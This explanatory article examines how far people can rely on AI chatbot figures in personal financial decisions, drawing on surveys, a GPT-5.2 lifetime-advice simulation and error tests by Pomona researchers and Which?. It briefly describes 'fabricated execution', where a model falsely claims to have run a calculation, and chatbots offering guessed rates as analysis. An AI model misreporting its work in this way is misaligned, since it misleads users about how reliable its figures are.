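# Calibration and verifiability of AI answers in high-stakes personal financial decisions

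## How AI chatbots produce the figures in a financial answer

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on large language models, which learn to continue a piece of writing by training on huge amounts of text. People ask them whether they can afford to retire, which debt to repay first and how much to put into shares. The replies tend to contain specific figures. The chatbot calculates some of these from what the person typed in, while others are closer to plausible numbers that fit the sentence. The two kinds look alike to the reader, and much of the dispute over AI financial advice concerns how far people can rely on these figures.

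Take a 45-year-old who has $200,000 saved, adds $1,000 at the end of each month for 20 years, and asks a chatbot what it will come to. Suppose the savings earn a return *r* each year after inflation (a "real" return), so that the answer is in today's dollars. The standard formula is

*F* = 200,000 × (1 + *r*)²⁰ + 1,000 × [(1 + *r*)²⁰ − 1] / *m*

where *m* = (1 + *r*)^(1/12) − 1 is the monthly return that compounds to *r* over a year. The first term is the existing savings after 20 years of growth. The second adds up the 240 deposits. The first deposit grows for 239 months and the last for none, which makes a geometric series, and the fraction is its sum.

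| Real return a year | The $200,000 becomes | The deposits become | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | $361,222 | $326,854 | $688,077 |
| 5% | $530,660 | $405,804 | $936,464 |
| 7% | $773,937 | $507,536 | $1,281,473 |

(Rounding to the nearest dollar puts the first row out by one.)

The answer is about $688,000, $936,000 or $1.28 million, depending on the return. The difference between the top and bottom rows is $593,000, more than the $440,000 the saver puts in over the whole period. Nobody knows what the return will be over the next 20 years, so a reply of "$936,464" is arithmetically correct to the dollar but could be off by hundreds of thousands of dollars as a forecast.

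Smaller choices in the formula also affect the result. Many calculators divide the annual rate by twelve instead of using *m*, which gives about $954,000 at 5%. The formula also assumes that the monthly $1,000 is in today's dollars, so the saver has to raise the deposit as prices rise. If the deposit stays at $1,000 while inflation runs at 2.5%, the 5% answer drops to about $863,000. Returns are also never a steady 5%, and a 20% fall in the market in the final month would turn $936,000 into $749,000.

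### Where a number can come from

The provenance of a figure is where it came from, and even this one short question can draw on six kinds of source.

| Origin | What it is | In the retirement answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplied input | A fact that the user gave | $200,000, $1,000 a month, 20 years |
| Looked-up fact | A value from a source that the chatbot consulted, such as a web page or a linked bank account | The latest inflation rate |
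| Assumption | A value that the model chose because nobody supplied it | A 5% real return |
| Executed calculation | A result from a program or calculator that actually ran | $936,464, returned by a short program |
| Written-out calculation | Arithmetic that the model produces as text, with no program run | The same sum, line by line in the reply |
| Guess | A figure produced without a calculation from the inputs, by recall, a rule of thumb or a plausible value | "Savers like you usually end up with around $900,000" |

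Most real answers combine figures produced in different ways. Errors in a calculation's inputs carry through to its result, so a calculation run on a poor assumption can easily be less accurate than a lucky guess.

Assumptions do the most damage when the chatbot doesn't state them. Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, described a case in WXXI News' *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* She told an AI model that her husband was joining her firm and asked how to structure the business. It firmly recommended an S corporation, which has some tax advantages. As she added facts, it ended up recommending an LLC, another type of company. The model must have assumed something about her business in its first answer that she had not yet told it, and she noticed only because she knew the field.

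A chatbot's guesses can leave a pattern in its figures. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, collected prompts from 1,000 US adults, added details of simulated households and sent them to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The recommendations clustered at round numbers, and those for retirement tended to follow fixed withdrawal rules instead of each household's circumstances. A more structured prompt, with fuller details of the household's finances and an explicit reference to lifetime planning, reduced this. The cluster of round numbers across households with different incomes and balances suggests that the model relied heavily on rules of thumb, although round numbers alone prove little because a sensible adviser also rounds.

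### What a language model does when it writes a number

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a group of digits. It uses the conversation so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces sums of money the same way it produces words. For example, it might produce "$936,464" as a dollar sign, "936", a comma and "464", though the split differs from model to model. The leading digits are already in the text before the model generates the last ones. This process doesn't include a calculator, so if the model gives an answer without working through the calculation, the figure may simply be a likely continuation of a sentence about retirement savings.

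Results improve when the model writes out the steps first, because each intermediate result becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next one. Reasoning models write long working before they reply, often hidden from the user. Current models usually get a calculation of this size right this way, but an early mistake or early rounding carries through to the final answer. The monthly return at 5% a year is 0.4074%. A model that rounds it to 0.4% in its working will report about $944,000 instead of $936,464, even if every later step is correct.

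When a chatbot can run code, the model writes a short program, still one token at a time:

```
r = 0.05
m = (1 + r)**(1/12) - 1
print(200000*(1 + r)**20 + 1000*((1 + r)**20 - 1)/m)
```

An interpreter, which is separate software, then runs the program and returns the result to the conversation, and the model copies it into the reply. The arithmetic no longer depends on prediction, and the program gives the same output every time it runs, whereas a model working in text may give a different figure when someone asks again. The model can still write the wrong program or miscopy the result, and the first line, `r = 0.05`, is still an assumption.

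A reader often cannot tell from the reply alone which of these processes took place. Some chatbots display the code they ran, but the sentence "you would have about $936,000" reads the same whichever process produced the figure. A reply can also include a false claim that the model ran a program or simulation, a failure known as fabricated execution.

### Calibration, discrimination and verifiability

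Three properties bear on whether a figure deserves reliance, and an answer can have any one of them without the others.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so it can't be judged from a single answer. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 tax questions and labels each answer "80% sure". It is well calibrated at that level if about 80 of the answers are correct, and overconfident if only 60 are.

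*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. Suppose two chatbots each get 70 out of 100 answers right. The first gives 70% confidence for every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check. The second is badly overconfident, giving 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one, but sorting its answers by confidence would put all the errors at the bottom of the list.

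A figure is *verifiable* if someone other than the model can check how it was produced and get the same result. Anyone with a spreadsheet can reproduce "$936,464, at 5% a year after inflation, compounded monthly, with deposits that keep pace with prices", but "You should have around $900,000 if markets behave" doesn't give the reader a calculation to reproduce. Someone who checks the first answer on a calculator that divides the annual rate by twelve will get $954,000 and may conclude that the chatbot made a mistake, when the only difference is how the annual rate was converted to a monthly one.

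The retirement question shows why calibration is hard to establish for the decisions that matter most. Suppose a chatbot gives an 80% chance that the savings will pass $700,000 in 20 years. One saver's result could not show whether 80% was right. Results from a thousand savers of the same age would be weaker evidence than a thousand independent results, because the savers would all live through the same markets and mostly succeed or fail together. Researchers can measure calibration on tax rules or loan calculations, where the right answer is available now, but evidence on long-run returns comes in too slowly. For those returns, a reader can check only how the figure follows from its assumptions.

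### Who asks AI about money, and what they ask

Surveys show that the practice is common, but their estimates differ. *How Consumers Are Leveraging AI in Financial Services* (2025), a set of slides from the consumer research company J.D. Power, reports a July 2025 survey in which 51% of respondents had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the past three months (20% several times and 31% a couple of times). J.D. Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices* presents this as a share of all US consumers and gives a sample of 4,000. But the slides also report that only 51% of people used AI tools for anything, while 72% used them at least occasionally for banking and financial services. These two figures cannot be shares of the same group. Most likely, the finance questions went only to people who already used AI, in which case the share of all consumers is nearer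 a quarter.

Later figures vary. J.D. Power's *Retail Banks Expand Financial Advice but Struggle to Drive Sustained Customer Engagement* (2026) put the share of bank and card customers at 53%, again over three months, while WXXI News reported 40% from a J.D. Power survey of 4,000 people. In another J.D. Power survey, about where people go for financial guidance, only 14% named AI tools, while 48% named friends or family. TD Bank's survey of 2,500 Americans, as described in American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*, found 55%, up from 10% a year earlier. The wording of the question probably explains a good part of the range, since someone who tried a chatbot once or twice in three months may not treat it as a regular source of guidance.

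Lloyds Banking Group found that 56% of British adults, around 28.8 million people, had used AI in the past 12 months to help manage their money. TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* (2025) covered the results that November. Choukhmane and colleagues cite Lloyds and J.D. Power when they say that around half of adults in Britain and the United States use these tools for financial guidance. That estimate may be too high for the United States if the 2025 survey has the problem it appears to have.

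The topics range from routine money management to decisions that span decades. In the 2025 survey, J.D. Power found that saving strategies (45%) and credit scores or cards (41%) were the most common topics, with investing at 36%, retirement planning at 22% and loans or mortgages at 20%. The British users asked more about long-term matters. The Lloyds release, carried in FF News' *Brits Bank on Tech*, put future planning such as pensions at 39%, investment research and recommendations at 37% and debt management at 26%.

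In the J.D. Power survey, 13% of people trusted AI information completely and felt no need to verify it, while another 40% mostly trusted it and sometimes double-checked. Among the British users, 80% worried about inaccurate or outdated information. Such worries do not necessarily stop people from acting on AI advice. J.D. Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance but Turn to AI* (2026) reports that 41% of AI users in Canada asked it for financial advice, and 73% of those acted on what they got.

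### ChatGPT's personal finance product

ChatGPT was the most popular tool in both the American and the British surveys. OpenAI later added a personal finance feature to it, launching a preview on 15 May 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan, which cost $100 a month according to Quartz. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), users can link accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot see full account numbers or make changes to the accounts. Users can also tell it things that no bank record contains, such as a loan from their parents, and it stores these for later conversations. OpenAI said that more than 200 million people a month already came to ChatGPT with money questions, and that it had built an internal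 benchmark with finance professionals to test the answers.

On 25 June OpenAI extended the product to US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. Since September, users have also been able to connect their credit report from Experian, a credit bureau, and their VantageScore 3.0 credit score, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ya permite ver el puntaje crediticio* (2026) reported.

When a user links their accounts, a chatbot can look up some figures, such as a balance the user might have misremembered. The rest of the answer can still rest on assumptions and guesses. In one of OpenAI's sample exchanges, a user with a $110,000 salary asks for help saving a little more. The reply lists spending by category from 1 February to 9 May, sets a monthly cap for most categories, and estimates what each change will save, for a total of about $705 a month.

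The reply's savings estimates of $200, $200, $150, $125 and $30 do add up to $705, but they do not match the spending. Dining came to about $1,620 over those 98 days, or roughly $500 a month, so a cap of $450 would save about $50. The reply's estimate was $150 to $250. Shopping ran at about $390 a month, so a cap of $300 would save $90, but the estimate was again $150 to $250. Transportation averaged $450 a month against a target of $400. If grocery spending falls in the middle of its weekly target range and the $30 subscription estimate is left unchanged, the whole plan would save about $290 a month.

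Spending may have risen in the most recent weeks, in which case the caps would reduce it by more than the averages suggest, but the sample reply gives no monthly breakdown. Even so, the advice to automatically move $500 a month into savings rests on estimates whose basis the user cannot see. These estimates appear beside real account data and the total is correct, so a reader who checked only the addition would find nothing wrong.

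### What makes a financial decision high-stakes

An error in a savings plan like that one shows up within a month or two, when the checking account runs low, and the user can lower the transfer. Some questions carry even less risk. For example, users told J.D. Power that chatbots had advised them to buy store-brand cereal. A decision becomes high-stakes when the sums are large relative to what the household owns, when years pass before anyone can tell whether the advice was good, and when the step is hard to undo, such as leaving a job for good or exchanging a pension for a lump sum.

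The retirement example has the first two of these features from the start and develops the third over time. Suppose the 45-year-old plans on $936,000 because a chatbot assumed a 5% return, but the actual return is 3%. At 55, the account holds about $408,000 instead of the expected $480,000, a gap the saver could easily blame on a few poor years in the market. Reaching the original target at 3% would have required deposits of about $1,760 a month from age 45. If the saver starts correcting at 55, the required deposit is about $2,780 a month, and at 65 there is no time left to make up the difference through deposits.

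## The case that AI financial advice already helps most people

Many people who have never asked a chatbot for advice reach 65 with too little saved. Choukhmane and colleagues surveyed US adults and found that a third of respondents owned no shares, and that in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. People who think AI advice already does more good than harm start from figures like these. They compare a chatbot with what its users do now and with the professional advice those users could actually get, rather than with perfect advice. By that standard, a chatbot can make mistakes and still leave most of its users better off.

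Tim de Silva, who co-wrote the study, thinks AI advice is better than what many people rely on now, such as friends, family and simple internet searches (Blumberg, *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, 2026). Blumberg reports that about 40% of Americans have worked with a human financial adviser. However, the study compared the chatbot's advice with what respondents were already doing with their money, not with advice from friends or search engines.

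### What human advisers recommend

Professional advisers set a lower bar for AI than one might expect. *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) describes a study in which trained auditors posed as clients and showed financial advisers different portfolios. Some chased returns by moving their money into whatever had recently gone up, which suits the adviser's financial interests. Others held very low-fee index funds, which track a whole market and earn advisers little. The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that were profitable for advisers. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

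Washington Monthly's *think twice about that financial advisor* (2012) places the audit in the Boston area and attributes the result to incentives, because the cheap funds that suit most customers generate little commission. According to ideas42's *Conflicts of interest in the investment industry*, such conflicts lower clients' returns by about 1% on average. If that means one percentage point a year, the 45-year-old with $200,000 saved would see a real return of 4% instead of 5%, and the balance at 65 would be about $802,000 instead of $936,000.

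Removing advisers' commissions might not be enough to fix their advice. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) studied how Canadian advisers invested their own money. The advisers traded often, chased returns, bought expensive active funds and diversified too little, much as their clients did. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, when they had no clients to sell to, so many of them probably believed in the advice they gave.

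This evidence is old and comes from one American city and Canada, so the advisers studied may not resemble the ones a person would meet today. The audit began in 2008, according to ideas42, which helped to set it up. A direct comparison of language models with human advisers would be better evidence. Choukhmane and colleagues cite one by Rumpf and co-authors (2026), in which language models adjusted their recommendations to a person's stated appetite for risk far more than human advisers did, but also varied a good deal from one answer to the next.

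### Simulating a lifetime of chatbot advice

Choukhmane and colleagues simulated how chatbot users would fare over 60 years. Each survey respondent wrote three prompts: a description of their finances, a request for advice on how much to spend over the coming year, and a request for advice on splitting savings between shares and safer options. Of the 1,000 responses, 33 failed a check for AI-written text and 15 were too vague, which left 952. Many prompts lacked the facts needed for a calculation. The descriptions of people's finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount.

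The simulation follows 1,000 invented people from age 22, when they have no savings, through retirement at 65 to death by 90. Each year the software picks a prompt from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the personal figures with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answers in up to 200 words. A second model, GPT-5 Mini, turns that answer into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of asset: cash and bonds, diversified share funds, individual stocks, and other risky assets such as crypto and gold. The software then draws the year's pay changes, job losses and investment returns at random, in line with US data.

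In the study's worked example, a 26-year-old takes home $62,223 from a salary of $68,810 and has $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund of three to six months of essential expenses, investing 15–25% of gross pay, and moving $300–$600 a month into an account for fun. GPT-5 Mini turned this into $12,445 for share funds, $5,400 for cash and bonds, and $44,378 for spending. The $12,445 is 20% of take-home pay, whereas 20% of gross pay would be $13,762. It is unclear where the $5,400 came from. It is exactly twelve times $450, the midpoint of the fun money, which the person was supposed to spend, but it is also close to the $5,396 needed to raise the emergency fund to four and a half months of take-home pay. Errors of this size matter little over thousands of simulated years, but the results reflect GPT-5 Mini's interpretation of GPT-5.2's advice.

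The benchmark was a life cycle model, an economic model of how a household should save, spend and invest over a lifetime of uncertain income and returns. Exact amounts vary between such models, but the optimal plan generally includes a buffer for bad years, a diversified holding of shares, and a smaller proportion in shares later in life.

By these standards the advice did well:

- Virtually everyone who followed it had more than $10,000 by age 30.
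- Nearly everyone owned shares, mostly through diversified funds. People with jobs held 73% of their wealth in shares in their forties and 59% in their early sixties.
- By retirement about half the simulated people held something like crypto or gold and about 35% held individual stocks, but each of these made up only 2–3% of the holder's wealth.

GPT-5.2's answers also covered topics that people had not asked about. Cash reserves appeared in 84% of its answers, though only 6% of respondents had mentioned them. It also recommended the kind of diversified fund that the audited advisers had tried to talk clients out of, which is probably the best argument for this view.

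The size of the gains is less certain. The simulation assumes that people follow the advice every year from age 22, and it leaves out the decisions about housing, insurance and credit that real respondents have had to make. In a more modest comparison, the study applies one round of advice to each respondent's actual finances. Share ownership rises by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average proportion of wealth in shares rises by about 5 points from around 30%. In the full simulation, that proportion is up to 40 points higher than respondents' own. Both comparisons assume that people follow the advice, and the study did not measure how many would.

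The researchers repeated the simulation with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model. Both produced similar gains and faults. GPT-5 Mini did the translation in every case, so this check would not reveal errors in its translation.

### Where the advice departs from the theory

The advice tells people to save more than the theory can easily justify. Leaving aside the chance of dying, the life cycle model scores a lifetime of spending as

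*U* = Σ *β*ᵗ · *c*ₜ^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*)

where *c*ₜ is spending in year *t*, *γ* measures how much the person dislikes risk, and *β* sets how much next year's spending counts relative to this year's. A *β* below 1 means that the person would rather spend sooner. Choukhmane and colleagues searched for the values that made people in the model behave most like people following the chatbot.

| Prompts | Model | *β* | *γ* |
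| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by respondents | GPT-5.2 | 1.034 | 5.3 |
| Written by respondents | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.054 | 5.1 |
| Written by respondents | GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.032 | 5.3 |
| Written by the researchers | GPT-5.2 | 0.990 | 4.7 |

The values of *γ* are ordinary, but a *β* of 1.034 is strange. Over 40 years it compounds to 3.8, so a 25-year-old would give spending at 65 nearly four times the weight of the same spending today. The researchers suggest that advisers might deliberately set high savings targets because people tend to fall short of them. That could be sensible for someone who saves half of what a chatbot recommends, but someone who follows the advice exactly gives up spending in their thirties for money they may never use.

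The advice also handled income shocks badly. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's recommended spending fell by a similar percentage even when they had plenty of savings. In the life cycle model, spending hardly changes because people use their savings to cover a bad year. Real households also cut back sharply after losing a job, so the advice repeated a common mistake instead of correcting it.

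GPT-5.2's advice also let portfolios drift with the market. If someone holds $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and shares rise by 20%, shares become 64% of the portfolio, and getting back to 60% means selling some. GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings and left existing holdings alone, so the proportion held in shares followed the market almost one for one. Choukhmane and colleagues cite earlier research that found about half that effect among real investors.

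### Round numbers and the 4% ceiling

In the simulation, 31% of recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and 34% of saving amounts were multiples of $5,000. If GPT-5.2 had calculated each rate from the person's age, pay and savings, only about one in ten would have been a multiple of 10%, even after rounding to whole percents.

A sensible adviser also rounds, but a rounded calculation still changes with its inputs. If the right rates for two people are 12% and 28%, rounding to the nearest 10% gives them 10% and 30%, while a rule of thumb might give both 20%.

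More than 98% of the recommended retirement withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a rule that many financial advisers use. If a retiree's savings earn 2% a year after inflation, spending them evenly down to zero by age 90 allows withdrawals of 5.1% a year starting at 65, but 21% a year starting at 85. Real retirees may live past 90 or need expensive care, so there are good reasons to withdraw less, but those reasons would not produce the same 4% ceiling at both ages.

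Some of the bunching came from the study's method. The researchers told GPT-5 Mini to take the midpoint of any range, which turns "15–25%" into 20%. In a separate check, they gave GPT-5.2 the person's full finances and asked for dollar amounts directly. The proportion of saving rates at multiples of 10% fell from 31.0% to 18.7%, which weakens the evidence from saving rates. The withdrawal pattern barely changed, with 92.4% of withdrawal rates still at or below 4%.

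### What a better prompt repaired

The researchers wrote the structured prompt that reduced the reliance on round numbers and fixed withdrawal rules, and called it "academic". Besides giving the client's finances, it instructed GPT-5.2 to act in the client's best interest and stated assumptions such as a 2% real return on safe savings. With this prompt, spending also dropped less after a job loss and recovered sooner. *β* fell to a more believable 0.990, but the portfolios still drifted.

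It isn't clear how much of this came from the fuller information. The academic prompt also described the client as single and unconcerned with wealth after death, which is a reason to spend faster in retirement regardless of the other details. Few users would think to mention it. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* gives an example of an ordinary prompt, which is a question about where to invest $50 initially and $25 a month after that.

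### How the advice differs with who writes the prompt

Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation using prompts from one group of respondents at a time, with identical pay, job losses and market returns. Average wealth at age 60 differed between groups by roughly 4–6%.

| Prompts written by | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | 2.9 points less in shares |
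| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions, compared with those who missed none | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | 1.6 points less in shares |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Less saving |

Lower average wealth does not always mean worse advice. Shares earn more on average because they are riskier, and a person who would sell in a panic may be better off with fewer of them.

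The researchers ran an experiment to find the source of the gender difference. They took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". GPT-5.2 recommended holding 1.50 percentage points less in diversified share funds when a woman wrote the prompt and it was labelled "woman" than when a man wrote it and it was labelled "man". About two-thirds of this gap (0.96 points) came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the rest (0.54 points) came from the label alone. Vereckey applies the same split to the gap in wealth, but the experiment measured only a single year's recommendation.

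These gaps are small compared with the gains in the full simulation, so they don't overturn the case for the average user. Still, it is awkward that the gender label changed the figure when the facts were the same, presumably because the model assumed something about women's finances or appetite for risk that the user had not told it. Labels for race had no clear effect.

### Changing mistaken beliefs about money

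Advice can also help by changing what people believe. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with US adults who worked full time. Participants rated their agreement with ten common misconceptions, such as that real estate is always a safe investment, on a scale from −100 to 100, without being told that these were misconceptions. In the main condition, they then discussed the one they believed most strongly with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed it to argue the opposite and supplied it with reasoning from finance professors.

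In the first experiment, with 239 people in the final sample, participants also discussed a neutral opinion, such as whether cats make better pets than dogs, to check whether any conversation would soften a strong view. Belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in the neutral opinion, or about 18 points more after adjusting for how strongly people had believed each one. Participants ended up closer to neutral on the misconception than to disagreeing with it. The change was still there ten days later, although only 41% of those invited back took part.

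The second experiment, with 721 people, compared different kinds of conversation. The persuading chatbot reduced belief by about 49 points relative to an unrelated task. This probably overstates the effect slightly, because the researchers dropped people who sent that chatbot fewer than three relevant messages but did not filter the other groups this way. A chatbot instructed to discuss the belief neutrally made no difference on average, but 27.6% of the people who used it became at least 5 points more convinced of the misconception, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task.

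Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* reports that Eric So, one of the experiment's authors, concludes that an off-the-shelf chatbot helps about as much as a text box where people write down their reasons. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because its neutral chatbot was instructed not to change anyone's mind, unlike an ordinary chatbot. But Ross and colleagues also asked GPT-4o several times to rate the misconceptions, and it sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed with the same one. An ordinary conversation with that model could easily have either reinforced or challenged such a misconception, though newer models may be more consistent.

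Whether people believed the chatbot depended partly on how credible it seemed. In the third experiment, with 289 people, arguments pitched at the participant's own level of financial knowledge reduced belief by 54 points. Arguments pitched well below that level reduced it by 29 points less, and people rated that chatbot as less competent and less convincing. In the first experiment, people with below-average financial knowledge found the chatbot more credible and changed their minds more, and the higher credibility explained part of the difference. This helped them because the reasoning came from finance professors. But people would presumably also be more likely to believe a wrong figure if the chatbot seemed credible, and those most persuaded would be the least able to check it.

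### From a good average to a particular figure

The simulation supports the claim that most people who followed the advice would save more, diversify more and take less risk as they aged. It does not show that the figure the chatbot gives a particular person is right. Suppose two people each earn $60,000, and one should save 10% of their pay and the other 30%. If the chatbot tells both to save 20%, its average recommendation is correct, but it is off by $6,000 a year for each person.

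Most respondents had so little in savings and shares that even generic advice would have moved them in the right direction. A leaflet recommending an index fund and a saving rate of 20% might have provided much of the same benefit. GPT-5.2 did adapt to its users more than a leaflet could. It recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income when a prompt mentioned worries such as inflation or recession, and about 10 points less when it mentioned financial hardship. These adjustments also go in a sensible direction, but the saving rate they start from could still be wrong.

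Choukhmane and colleagues tested how stable the individual figures are by running each respondent's prompt through the whole process five times. For the typical respondent, the standard deviation of the answers (roughly, how far they spread around their average) was $3,220 for annual spending and 6.5 percentage points for the proportion in shares. On savings of $200,000, 6.5 points is $13,000. Most of this variation came from GPT-5.2 writing different advice, since translating the same advice five times gave spreads of only $335 and 1.6 points. Five matching answers could still have been wrong, but when the answers differ, they cannot all be the best figure for that person.

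Such variation has less effect in the simulation because the model gives a new answer every year. If the errors in different years are independent, a spread of 6.5 points in one answer shrinks to about 1 point in the average of 40. Some people might also consult a chatbot every year about routine saving, so that next year's answer can make up for a bad one this year. Averaging does not protect someone who asks once whether to exchange a pension for a lump sum and acts on the reply. The simulation includes no decisions of that kind, and it was not designed to detect what critics measure when they count wrong answers to specific questions.

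## The case that AI errors about money are too costly and too hard to notice

Critics of AI financial advice care more about the quality of each individual answer than about average quality. They argue that wrong answers are common and that the people who receive them usually don't find out. Academics, a consumer group and a software company have tested the first claim with sets of questions. The second claim rests mainly on an argument about what kind of product financial advice is.

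### Why a fluent error does more harm than an obvious one

Pawan Jain, a finance professor, made this argument in a July 2026 article in The Conversation, which also ran in Live Science as *AI is giving people bad money advice*. He imagines Suzy, a newly retired 63-year-old, asking a chatbot when to start taking Social Security, the US state pension, and how to handle her savings without paying too much tax. The chatbot tells her to claim now and to convert a certain amount of her savings to a different kind of retirement account. The reply is calm in tone and includes reasoning, but it may not have accounted for her spouse being younger and in poor health, which can reverse the answer on when to claim. The conversion may also raise what she pays two years later for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

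Jain's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some failures are obvious. The user notices, trusts the chatbot less and goes to a professional sooner, so little harm is done.
2. Other failures are fluent and confident. The user has no reason to doubt the answer and never calls a professional.
3. Time doesn't correct the mistake, because financial advice is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even some time after receiving it. A tax error may surface only in an audit, and a bad plan for drawing down savings only when the market falls.
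4. Chatbots are least reliable on rare, complicated decisions, such as exercising stock options or dividing assets in a divorce, and these tend to be the expensive ones.

If this is right, a falling error rate doesn't guarantee less harm. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, and users catch 12 of the errors because they are silly. A newer version gets 10 wrong, but users catch just one. The error rate has halved, but uncaught errors have risen from eight to nine.

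Jain believes that fluent failures are the more common kind in finance, but he gives no data on how often each kind happens. Not every answer about money is a credence good, either. Anyone can look up this year's tax-free savings allowance in a minute, although a user who sees nothing wrong has no reason to check.

Human advice is a credence good too, and Jain accepts that advisers are not always right. But Amal Jolly, who runs the software company Saturn, says that people who rely on chatbots lose protections such as the compensation they could get after bad advice from a human (CNews, *ИИ врет вам всегда*, 2026).

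The argument also assumes that the user would otherwise have called a professional. Most Americans have never worked with a financial adviser. In Britain, a full round of regulated advice costs around £2,000, according to a talk by Saturn's founders that Baxter covers in *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system*. For someone who would never have paid that, a chatbot replaces a friend or a search engine, and they lose nothing from the missing phone call that Jain describes.

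### A survey of losses

Jain cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, as evidence that people are already losing money. In the survey, 19% of respondents said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, as did 27% of Gen Z investors. Jain thinks this is probably an undercount, because people can report only the losses they notice.

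The survey is weak evidence, and its 19% figure could be too high or too low. Someone who bought shares on a chatbot's suggestion and then saw them fall would count as having lost money even if the advice was sound. The figure also doesn't compare losses with gains, or with what people lose by following friends or their own hunches.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with a 2025 Pew Research Center finding, cited in Jain's article, that 34% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT. If 19% of all adults had lost more than $100, they would equal more than half the number who had ever used the most popular chatbot. People use other chatbots too, but Pearl's sample probably had a higher share of AI users than the general population. Pearl also has a commercial interest in people turning to professionals.

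### The rent-to-own television

Tests with known answers are better evidence. In late March 2025, Gary Smith, Valentina Liberman and Isaac Warshaw of Pomona College asked four chatbots 12 financial questions. A reply earned one point if both the analysis and the calculation were right, half a point if only the analysis was right, and nothing if the analysis was wrong. ChatGPT-4o scored 5 out of 12, DeepSeek-V2 scored 4, Grok 3 Beta scored 3 and Gemini 2 scored 1.5. Mind Matters published the results in April as *LLMs Still Cannot be Trusted for Financial Advice*.

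One question concerned a $999.99 television that a shop would rent out for $175.50 a month, with the customer owning it after 12 months. The payments come to $2,106, so the customer pays $1,106.01 more than the cash price. To treat this as a loan, we look for the monthly interest rate *i* at which 12 payments exactly repay $999.99:

999.99 = 175.50 × [1 − (1 + *i*)⁻¹²] / *i*

The monthly rate is about 13.85%. Multiplying by 12 gives an annual percentage rate (APR) of 166%. If the first payment is due at purchase, the customer borrows less for a shorter time and the APR is 213%.

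None of the chatbots gave either figure. ChatGPT wrote that the rate was "likely over 100%", which is true. Gemini gave no rate. DeepSeek divided $1,106.01 by $999.99 and got 110.6%, as though the customer owed the full price all year. But the debt shrinks with every payment and averages about $666, and $1,106 is 166% of that. Grok guessed 187%, "based on similar lease-to-own examples".

DeepSeek's mistake might have done no harm here, because a rate of 110% is as good a reason to avoid the plan as 166%. But it would matter in a closer case. Suppose someone can borrow $1,000 with a loan repaid in 12 equal monthly payments totaling $1,150, or use a credit card at 22%. DeepSeek's method gives the loan a rate of 15%, which makes it look cheaper than the card. The loan's true APR is about 26.6%, so the card is the better choice.

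Some of the other errors were cruder. Grok added $3,700 of rent to $200 of utilities and got $4,900. When asked for the first-year return on buying a home to live in, all four chatbots counted the costs and ignored the rent the owner would save, so every answer was negative. The only question all four got right was about tax strategies for paying a child's college costs. It needed no financial analysis, since the answer is a widely published rule about gifts.

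### The tests by Which?

AI tools can miss mistakes in a user's question. In September 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked six tools 40 questions about money, consumer rights and other everyday matters. One question asked how to invest the annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, and deliberately gave the allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000. According to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*, ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to exceed the limit. When asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge for the service alongside the free government one.

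Which? later tested five tools on 15 of the most searched-for personal finance questions. Its specialists marked each reply out of 20 on five criteria: accuracy, honesty, relevance and usefulness, clarity and context, and ethical responsibility. In the Which? podcast *Can AI replace financial advice?*, Josh Wilson, the data journalist in charge, told Rowe that the tools did well when the answer was easy to find online, such as the value of the state pension. When he asked how much he could borrow for a mortgage, most sensibly asked about his income and deposit.

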